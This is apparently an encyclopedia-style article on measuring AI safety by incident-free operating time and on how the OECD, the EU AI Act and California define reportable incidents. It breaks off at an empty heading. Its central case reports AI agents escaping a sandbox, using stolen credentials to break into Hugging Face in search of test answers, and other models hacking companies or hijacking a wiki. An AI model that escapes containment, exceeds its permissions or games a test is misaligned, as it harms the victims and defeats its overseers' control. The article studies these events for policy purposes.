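# Incident-free operating time as a safety measure for AI systems, and what counts as an incident

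## What incident-free operating time measures

Incident-free operating time is how long a system runs, or how much use it gets, without a specified kind of harmful event. Engineers usually quote it as an average. The best-known version is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure of a repairable system to the next. The equivalent for items that aren't repaired, such as light bulbs, is the mean time to failure. Manufacturers print MTBF figures on data sheets, maintenance planners use them to schedule work, and railways use a version based on distance travelled. In recent years, statisticians and engineers have proposed applying the same calculation to AI systems, including chatbots and agents (which act through software tools as well as producing text).

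The arithmetic takes a few lines. Deciding what goes into it is harder, and the vocabulary needs some care first.

### Failures, hazards and incidents

Suppose a company assigns an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database. If the agent leaves the duplicates in place, that is a *failure* even if nobody is worse off, because the system did not do what its specification required. The agent's permission to delete whole tables is a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. *Harm* is the loss itself, such as a year of customer records permanently deleted. If the agent issues a command to delete a table and a permission check blocks it, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

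An *incident* is any event that meets a stated safety definition. One company might count only lost records, another might also count blocked commands, and statutes use still other definitions. An incident figure is nearly meaningless without its definition.

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which incidents are counted, measured in hours, miles, conversations or tool calls. The *incident rate*, written λ (lambda), is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Five incidents in 10,000 hours give λ = 0.0005 per hour, or one incident per 2,000 hours.

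A failure rate should count all operating time, including time from units that didn't fail. Suppose ten identical components are each tested until they fail or reach 1,000 hours. Six fail, four are still running at the end, and the ten together have run for 7,502 hours. The failure rate is 6/7,502, or about 0.0008 per hour, and the mean time between failures is about 1,250 hours. Averaging over only the six that failed would give 584 hours, less than half the correct figure, because it leaves out the 4,000 hours that the survivors ran. The same mistake is easy to make with AI systems if the record includes only the sessions that went wrong.

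Leaving out exposure altogether is a worse mistake. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed reports from four companies that tested driverless cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode. Crashes are separate events and much rarer. Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox, 224 against 58, but a lower rate because it drove much further. Waymo's rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, or about one disengagement every 12,000 miles, and Zoox's was 0.593, or about one every 1,700 miles.

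### From a rate to a probability

An incident rate summarizes past operation. Using it to estimate the chance of getting through a future period without an incident requires an assumption, usually that the rate is constant, so that every hour of operation carries the same small risk, whatever happened before.

Take λ = 0.001 per hour. The chance of one clean hour is then about 0.999, and the chance of t clean hours in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself t times. More exactly, cut the period t into n equal slices. Each slice passes without a failure with probability close to 1 − λt/n, so all of them do with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get finer this approaches

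R(t) = exp(−λt),

which engineers call the reliability function or survival probability. The average time to the next failure is the area under that curve from zero to infinity, and the area comes to 1/λ. Hence the rule that MTBF equals 1/λ when the rate is constant.

When t equals the MTBF, the survival probability is exp(−1), or 0.368, so a system with an MTBF of 1,000 hours has only a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure. *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through the same case with a rate of 0.01 per hour and a period of 100 hours, and gives a failure probability of 0.6321. The survival probability is lower than the 50% many people expect because a minority of very long runs pulls the mean well above the median, which is 0.693/λ.

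| Hours of operation | Chance of no failure if the MTBF is 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 693 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% |

An operator who wants a 95% chance of running a system for 1,000 hours without a failure needs a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 19,500 hours. A thousand copies of a system running at once accumulate 1,000 hours of operating time every hour, so if each has an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the operator should expect about one failure an hour across all of them.

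Reliability engineers describe a machine's failure rate over its life with a "bathtub curve", which starts high as defects come to light, stays flat for a long stretch, then rises as parts wear out. NIST recommends the constant-rate model for the flat stretch, and notes that one can approximate a changing rate with a series of constant rates, week by week or month by month.

The California data give some reason to doubt that incidents in AI systems occur at a steady rate. Pan and colleagues estimate that Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. At 7% a month, Cruise's rate after two years would be less than a fifth of where it began, so a two-year average would not describe the early cars or the late ones. The disengagements also came in clumps. After allowing for the trend, the monthly counts for Waymo and Pony AI still had two to three times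 the variance that the model predicts. When the researchers widened their error margins to match, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change.

### Three figures that people mix up

A sign at a factory gate might show the number of days since the last accident. This count differs from the mean time between failures (MTBF), and neither is a forecast.

If a system has run for 10,000 hours with five incidents, the latest at hour 9,700, the time since the last incident is 300 hours and the average time between incidents is 2,000 hours. If the incident rate is constant, the predicted chance of at least one incident in the next 500 hours is 1 − exp(−500/2,000), or 22%.

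If the latest incident had happened at hour 6,000 and everything else were the same, the time since the last incident would be 4,000 hours instead of 300. The average would still be 2,000 hours and the prediction would still be 22%.

This follows from the formula. If a system has already survived s hours, its chance of surviving t more is exp(−λ(s+t)) divided by exp(−λs), which simplifies to exp(−λt). Statisticians call this property memorylessness. When the rate is known and constant, a quiet spell makes a later incident neither more nor less likely. In practice nobody knows λ exactly, and a long quiet spell is some evidence that it is low. The strength of that evidence depends on the exposure, and it is often weaker than people hope.

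### A reliable system can be unsafe

This arithmetic works for any countable event, so it isn't specific to safety. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, distinguishes reliability, which concerns whether a system performs its intended function, from safety, which concerns whether it causes unintended harm.

A system can meet its specification and still cause harm, or fail often without harming anyone. For example, a chatbot's only specification might be to follow the user's instructions. If a fraudster asks it for a thousand convincing emails that impersonate a bank and it writes them all without an error, it has a perfect record against that specification, but the better it works, the more people lose money. An agent that stops to ask for help on a third of its tasks, because it cannot tell which files it may change, fails often and is tiresome to use, but those failures hurt nobody if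 stopping leaves everything as it was.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can happen without any component failing, when working parts interact in an unsafe way. Similarly, people can reliably meet production targets while compromising safety. They criticise organisational researchers who called an organisation "highly reliable" if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. They argue that almost anyone would pass that test, because one can imagine a catastrophe in every second of a dangerous activity. They want accident rates for a particular activity over a common operating time, and they note that landing on aircraft carriers, a favourite example of high reliability, has a relatively high accident rate by that standard.

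Nancy Leveson writes more bluntly that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". An engineer with more than thirty years in reliability work quotes this line in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* and grants that an operation can be reliable and unsafe, or safe and unreliable, but maintains from experience that the two are correlated. That may well be true of a chemical plant, where a burst pipe is both a breakdown and a danger, but it's a weaker guide to a system that people can use for harm.

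One solution is to broaden the definition of "failure" to include unsafe behaviour. This is legitimate, but the resulting mean time between failures (MTBF) can mislead. Suppose an agent runs for 1,000 hours with 49 harmless stops and one destructive action. If all 50 count as failures, its MTBF is 20 hours. The developer then makes the agent less inclined to stop, and in the next 1,000 hours it has nine harmless stops and four destructive actions. Its MTBF has risen to 77 hours, nearly a fourfold improvement, although destructive actions have become four times as common. (With counts this small, chance alone could explain the change, but the MTBF would rise in the same way if the change were real.) An MTBF meant to measure safety therefore has to count harmful incidents separately.

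### How the measure reached AI

The idea of modelling AI failures as a stream of events over time goes back at least to 1990, when Bastani and Chen described the failures of an AI program as two independent streams. One dwindles as developers fix faults, and the other continues at a fixed rate however long testing lasts. If their model is right, the program's mean time between failures (MTBF) rises towards a ceiling.

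Hong, Lian and colleagues revived that model in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021, published in a journal in 2023). Ordinary software-reliability theory assumes that enough testing brings the chance of failure down towards zero, but they doubted that this holds for machine learning, where some errors may be impossible to remove. Their framework, SMART, is named after the initials of its five parts, which cover the system's structure, suitable metrics, the causes of failure, reliability estimation and test planning. They start from a definition of reliability whose key elements are failure, time and environment. For AI, they argued, time is often better measured by the number of calls to an algorithm or the miles a car has driven than by the calendar. The environment has to include the training data, since an object absent from that data lies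 outside the conditions for which developers prepared the system.

They also reviewed the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. They judged 72 of its 126 cases to be related to reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. These cases show that the failures can be serious, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how much the AI systems were used.

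Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) explicitly propose applying mean time between failures (MTBF) to AI systems in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*. They count any underperformance against the intended function as a failure, from a wrong answer to a crash. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, recommends the measure to policymakers in much the same words, but with a major condition, "assuming the incidents are defined and data are available".

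Mishra and colleagues tested the method on service problems reported on OpenAI's public status page from 1 May to 21 October 2024. They sorted 91 failure events by subsystem and assigned 17 to ChatGPT's code and software. Seventeen failures in 173 days give an MTBF of about 10 days, or 0.098 failures a day. Their table lists 9.8 "per day", which must mean per hundred days.

The ten-day figure depends heavily on which events are counted. The same breakdown lists nine further ChatGPT events under computing and one under data. Including them lowers the MTBF to a little over six days, with no change in how the product behaved. The paper lists ChatGPT faults such as surges in demand, excessive captcha requests and an unavailable voice feature. A harmful answer delivered promptly would not appear on a status page. The paper reasonably calls its analysis subjective and illustrative. Ten days is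 a rough measure of how often one part of the service broke down, and it gives no indication of how often ChatGPT harmed anyone.

Pan and colleagues, whose second author, Yili Hong, also led the 2021 paper, supply the rule that such figures need. A reliability claim is valid only with three things together:

- a failure definition, which should cover unacceptable conduct (unauthorised actions, privacy breaches, unsafe tool use) as well as wrong results
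- operating conditions, which they call the operational envelope: the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system relies on, and the attacks it may face
- evidence, from testing before release and from monitoring afterwards, which counts only while those conditions stay materially the same

Their definition of failure differs from the 2024 one, which changes the count. For Mishra and colleagues, an agent that gives up has underperformed and therefore failed. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system abstains or passes the matter to a person because it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and add that a correct answer can follow unsafe tool calls, so an evaluator has to examine the whole course of a task. Two careful engineers using different definitions could watch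 the same agent for a month and correctly report very different MTBFs.

The rule is still mostly an aspiration for AI agents. Pan and colleagues say the statistical tools are ready to use once someone logs unsafe tool calls or departures from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), along with the task-hours or tool calls over which they occurred. They found no long-running field record of that kind. Existing registries describe what went wrong without recording the exposure, and Pan and colleagues decline to calculate any rate from them.

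## Which events count as an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in counts as an incident under some official definitions but not others.

The definitions disagree because anyone who writes one has to settle at least seven matters:

- whether harm must have happened, or whether it is enough that it could have
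- which kinds of harm qualify (injury, financial loss, damaged property, violated rights)
- how severe the harm must be
- how directly the AI system must have caused it
- at which stage the event may occur: training, testing, use inside the company or use by the public
- whether deliberate misuse qualifies, or only malfunction
- whether a chain of linked events counts once or many times

The break-in is a useful case to work through because it falls close to the line on most of them.

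### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to spread through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials. OpenAI had instructed them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

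The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, puts the number of agents at more than 700. Nobody was hurt, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

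### The OECD's wide definition

*Name it to tame it*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems". The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD consulted experts and officials for more than 18 months on terms that countries could share.

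The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it has not caused harm but could plausibly lead to one of the harms that define an AI incident. This includes near misses, so an agent's attempt to delete a customer database would be an AI hazard if it were blocked and an AI incident if it succeeded.

A few words make this definition very wide. "Development" brings in events during training and testing. "Use" brings in deliberate misuse, where the system does exactly what someone wanted. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that people had conducted with AI agents. The agents may have followed their instructions perfectly, but if the attack harmed anyone it was an AI incident. There is also no minimum severity. An agent that deletes one person's holiday photos has arguably harmed property, and it adds as much to the count as one that shuts down a hospital. (The OECD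 has separate terms for serious incidents and disasters.)

The Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition fairly easily. Agents under development entered another company's systems without permission, and that company had to find them and shut them out. The main open question is whether a break-in that destroys nothing harms property.

The OECD leaves each country free to decide which incidents and hazards to regulate. Two governments could therefore adopt its terms and still publish incident counts that aren't comparable.

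### The EU's serious incidents

Laws that require companies to report incidents tend to use narrower terms, and they are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a November 2025 paper, found that only China and the European Union had mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

The EU's term is "serious incident". Article 3(49) of its AI Act applies it to any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that results, directly or indirectly, in one of the following:

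- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list resembles the OECD's, with a severity threshold added. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has broadly criticized. The text doesn't specify how much property damage is serious. The word "incident" also appears in its own definition, so it isn't obvious whether misuse without a malfunction qualifies.

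Two reporting duties rely on this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. Under the text in Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. A company therefore can't wait for proof if it has good reason to think its software contributed to a death.

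It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for one of these duties, the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Article 73 belongs to a different chapter of the Act, so its formal date may not have moved, but a duty on providers of high-risk systems probably has little to apply to until the other high-risk rules start. A low number of Article 73 reports in 2026 or 2027 would therefore not be evidence that high-risk systems are safe.

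The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which circulates as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly excludes the duty in Article 55(1)(c), which is the one that matters for OpenAI. That provision requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The Omnibus delay concerns high-risk systems, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

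A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds detail to the EU AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists deadlines that range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The drafters evidently expected some cyberattacks to be serious incidents, although a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition.

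The code also deals with near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that a company can be obliged to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model because of near misses. According to act legal's summary, near-miss data also belong in a serious incident report if there is reason to think they are connected to the incident. Near misses can thus be used as supporting information in such a report, but they do not count as serious incidents themselves.

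### Does a test count?

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the AI Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejects this. He says the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* put it slightly differently, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

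If the Commission is right, whether an escape counts depends on where the model goes next. Suppose two identical models escape from identical sandboxes, and one breaks into a server in Frankfurt while the other breaks into a server in Ohio that no European uses. Only the Frankfurt break-in would clearly count. Yet both escapes are equally good evidence of how often the developer loses control of its models, and someone who calculated an incident rate from EU reports might count only one.

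*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The most likely grounds for reporting the intrusion are serious harm to property and, if the agents took personal data, a breach of data-protection law. Both depend on what the agents happened to find after they got in.

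OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but officials have described the notification differently. In the summer, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them voluntarily before going public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In November, journalists asked Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, whether the companies had reported such incidents as the Act requires, and she said yes. Only a mandatory report implies that the event met the legal definition of an incident, though a voluntary briefing may contain the same facts.

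OpenAI also sent the Commission a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and filled with their own messages. Hennis, who writes for a compliance-training firm, doubts that this met the definition in Article 3(49), since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and the damage to property was slight. He suggests that OpenAI filed anyway because the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky to file in doubtful cases. If he is right, the number of serious incident reports a company files depends partly on how cautious its lawyers are.

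### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to notify the state's emergency services office of any "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena.

Most of the definition requires actual harm. It covers death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The Hugging Face intrusion fell far short of all these criteria.

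The only other category covers deception and requires no harm. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find each of these conditions uncertain in the Hugging Face case.

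Deception is the least clear category. The agents appeared deceptive when they bypassed their restrictions and sought stolen answers, but they may simply have been using every available means to finish the task. It was unclear from the public accounts in July whether they had tried to hide their actions.

KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion for evaluations more narrowly, and their reading seems closer to the wording. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. In an April test of Anthropic's Mythos model, a researcher asked an early version to escape from its isolated system and send a message, and it did. The exclusion fits that escape much better, at least until the model went beyond the request and built itself a route to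 the wider internet.

The hardest condition to meet is probably the increase in catastrophic risk. Almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the possible damage a little, and Arnold and Llerena think this break-in was far from causing mass casualties. But one could argue that the condition is met, because the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents had just done both.

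Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena object more generally to the deception category. A company often can't tell whether an event involved deception or revealed a new risk until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

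GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, treats the result in California as a gap in the law. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The table lists this proposal alongside the existing definitions.

| Definition | Does the Hugging Face intrusion count? | Added to the count |
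|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes, if a break-in is harm to property | 1 |
| EU "serious incident", high-risk systems (Article 73) | No, the agents were not a high-risk system on the market | 0 |
| EU "serious incident", general-purpose models (Article 55) | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch; doubtful if the Act does not cover testing | 1 or 0 |
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state | 0 |
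| New York RAISE Act | Same wording as California, and not yet in force | 0 |
| GovAI's proposal | Yes, as an incident during evaluation | 1 |

Suppose OpenAI's test agents had run for a hypothetical 100,000 hours that summer with no other trouble. The average time between incidents would be 100,000 hours under the OECD definition, which would count one incident, but undefined under California's, which would count none.

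### One intrusion or seven hundred?

People who agree that the intrusion counts as an incident still have to decide how many incidents it was. It was one campaign against one company, but more than 700 agents took part and carried out more than 17,000 actions. Over the same invented 100,000 hours, counting the campaign gives one incident per 100,000 hours, counting each agent gives one about every 143 hours, and counting each action gives one about every six hours.

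The two shorter figures are hard to defend as a mean time between incidents. The constant-rate formula assumes incidents are independent, but these agents worked together, so their 700 breaches are far from 700 separate pieces of evidence about how often a test goes wrong. Anyone who relied on the 143-hour figure would expect another breach almost as soon as OpenAI restarted its tests.

A count can also merge too many events into one incident. In a single disclosure at the end of July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity testing. If the break-ins happened in separate test runs, each run was a separate opportunity for a model to escape the test environment, and three is the better count even if the same mistake in the test set-up explains all of them. A shared cause still matters for the forecast, because fixing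 it could prevent all three from recurring.

A workable rule is to count one incident for each separate loss of control, then record the number of agents, the number of victims and the size of the loss as measures of severity. None of the legal definitions requires this. Under the EU code, a provider may group several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, so there can be fewer reports than incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that one event may trigger reporting duties under several EU laws, so adding up the regulators' figures could count that event more than once.

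In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Even a company with perfect logs could honestly give several different totals, depending on whether it counted test runs, agents or victims.

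### Harm without a single cause

The Hugging Face intrusion is an easy case for causation because the agents broke in themselves. More often, the harm comes about through a person's actions. For example, a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, and a patient takes it and falls ill. The words "directly or indirectly" in the OECD and EU definitions cover this case. The natural test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. If the patient would have taken the same dose anyway, the chatbot didn't cause the illness.

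This test can fail when several systems act together. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. Their example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began to react to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination.

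Suppose ten petrol stations in a town each use a pricing algorithm, and all ten algorithms have learned not to undercut the others. Drivers pay ten cents a litre too much, and they would still overpay if any one station switched its algorithm off, because the other nine would keep the price up. If an algorithm causes an incident only when the harm would not have happened without it, none of the ten has caused one, even though drivers would have paid less if none of the algorithms had existed. If there were only two stations, and switching off either algorithm would bring the price down, both algorithms would have caused an incident by the same test. Similar behaviour by similar software therefore produces no incidents in one town and two in another.

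Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. An investigator could examine each trading program separately and find that it had followed its rules.

The OECD's wording covers such cases better than the EU's, because it refers to "one or more AI systems" and to a "series of events", whereas Article 3(49) refers to "an AI system". Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the final guidance to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction between systems. That would help to get the event recorded, but it would not settle whose record it belongs on. If all ten owners report a full incident, the town's total is ten times too high. Giving each owner a tenth of an incident corrects the total, but is a poor measure of any one algorithm,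 since its behaviour depends on the others. It is probably most sensible to count one incident for the whole market and divide it by the combined operating time of all the algorithms in it. The resulting rate would describe the market, so no developer could quote it as the safety record of its own product.

Small harms from a single system can also add up. If a lending model wrongly charges 100,000 customers €50 each, the total is €5 million, but no single decision seriously harms anyone's property. Whether this is a serious incident depends on whether a regulator assesses the decisions individually or together. For fundamental rights, the Commission's draft guidance assesses infringements together. According to A&O Shearman, it treats an infringement as reportable only if it significantly interferes with protected rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system discriminates or a biometric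 system frequently misidentifies people from certain backgrounds. Unfair rejections may therefore count as an incident only when they form a pattern. California's catastrophe threshold, by contrast, requires the 50 casualties or the billion dollars in losses to come from a single incident, so losses from unrelated events are not added together.

Cumulative harm is also difficult to include in a mean time between incidents because the incident has no obvious date. The EU code requires the provider to give the start and end of a serious incident, or its best approximation. If the lending model overcharged people for eight months, the incident didn't happen at a single moment, and there was no well-defined interval before the next one. The share of customers it overcharged would be more informative than any average time.

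### How wide should the definition be?

Arnold and Llerena argue for a wide definition because, if companies only have to report mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will learn almost nothing that it couldn't get from the news. They would rather have companies report whatever is most likely to change people's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields like biology and hacking, and failures of safeguards. They also want the law to cover models that the public can't use yet. Developers are likely to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so a definition limited to public products would miss the period when the developer knows least about a model.

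The argument for including near misses is that luck often separates them from incidents. If Hugging Face's defences had held, OpenAI's agents would have escaped their sandbox just as skilfully but harmed no other company. A definition that requires harm would exclude that escape, although OpenAI's containment would have been just as faulty. GovAI adds that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require reports.

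There are also good reasons for a narrow definition. Reports take money and staff time to write, and someone has to read them. The EU's AI Office has around 125 staff, which Benifei has warned is far too few. Agents can take thousands of actions in a few hours, so a rule that made every blocked command reportable could flood the office with trivial reports and make it hard to spot another incident like the Hugging Face one.

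Near misses are also harder to compare than deaths or stolen data, because two engineers may reasonably disagree about whether an event could have caused harm. A developer that tests aggressively and logs everything will also record more near misses than a careless competitor whose systems behave no better. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to assess less.

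They would ease the burden by requiring more detail for more severe events. Many events would need only a brief notice, which companies could submit periodically, in aggregate and without names. Fewer events would require fuller disclosure. GovAI similarly reserves independent investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and proposes trial arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly. These measures address the objection about burden fairly well. They do less to make incident counts comparable, since a developer that looks harder will still find more incidents.

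The main danger for an incident rate is counting near misses together with harmful incidents, which misleads in the same way as counting harmless stops together with destructive actions. It can make an improvement look like a decline. For example, an agent might delete something important six times in 10,000 hours, while permission checks block four other attempts. The developer extends the checks, and in the next 10,000 hours there is one harmful deletion and 11 blocked attempts. The combined average falls from 1,000 hours per event to 833. Separate counts would show that harmful deletions dropped from six to one, but also that the agent now attempts dangerous deletions slightly more often and depends on the checks to stop them.

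Much of the dispute over near misses therefore concerns what companies should have to report. A regulator can require companies to report both harmful incidents and near misses, and publish a separate count of each. OpenAI's record for July 2026 would then include the Hugging Face intrusion as one harmful incident. In the same week, the company disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That escape would count as a near miss unless the post did damage.

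## When an unsafe output counts as an incident

Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are rare, but chatbots and agents produce outputs all day, and some are unsafe. An *unsafe output* is a text, image, recommendation or action that breaks a stated safety rule, whether or not harm follows. Many unsafe outputs hurt nobody because nobody acts on them or somebody steps in first. Whether one counts as an incident depends on how close to harm an event must come to be counted.

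### From output to harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses the term "chain of harm" for the series of events that leads from an AI system's deployment to the harm. The study draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and counts a case as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines in a year, and its developer somehow manages to follow every wrong answer to its end. (The figures are invented.)

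| Link in the chain | Events | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose | 200 | 5,000 answers |
| Someone reads the answer and believes it | 120 | 8,300 answers |
| Someone asks a pharmacist for that dose | 30 | 33,000 answers |
| A patient takes the dose | 5 | 200,000 answers |
| The patient falls ill | 2 | 500,000 answers |

The developer could truthfully report one incident per 5,000 answers or one per 500,000. The first figure is more informative about the chatbot. The second depends heavily on other people, so if the pharmacists became careless, illnesses could multiply without any change in the software. It is also based on very few cases, so a rise from two illnesses to four the next year could easily be chance.

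Counting every unsafe output as an incident gives more data, but it misses harm that doesn't involve an unsafe output. Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm include "integration harm", an unintended consequence of using a system in a particular setting, and "harm by design", where the system does what its makers intended. Examples of harm by design include online marketplaces accused of rigging their search rankings to favour their own brands. Someone checking each page of results separately would see nothing unusual.

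### Writing the rules

To count unsafe outputs, someone first has to write down what is unsafe. One of the more detailed attempts comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that runs benchmarks for the AI industry. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its test for general-purpose chatbots, which covers 12 categories in three groups:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
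- non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy
- contextual hazards, which matter in some products and not others: sexual content, and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections

In most crime categories, a response may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. Raters judge the response and not the prompt, so a polite answer to a hateful question is not rated unsafe. Characters in a story may say things the chatbot may not say in its own voice. For example, a character may urge an accomplice to go through with a bank robbery.

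The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each category, and a system's score is the percentage of its responses that break a rule. MLCommons paid companies to write prompts likely to draw out bad answers, so the score differs greatly from the rate in ordinary use. The score also depends on how hard the questioner tries. In a preliminary study for the project, the firm PRISM Eval automatically refined its prompts, and the rate at which they elicited harmful behaviour rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

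Ghosh and colleagues say they did not design the categories to assess the risk of actual harm. A violation is therefore an unsafe output, and calling it an incident requires a further decision.

### Five hard cases

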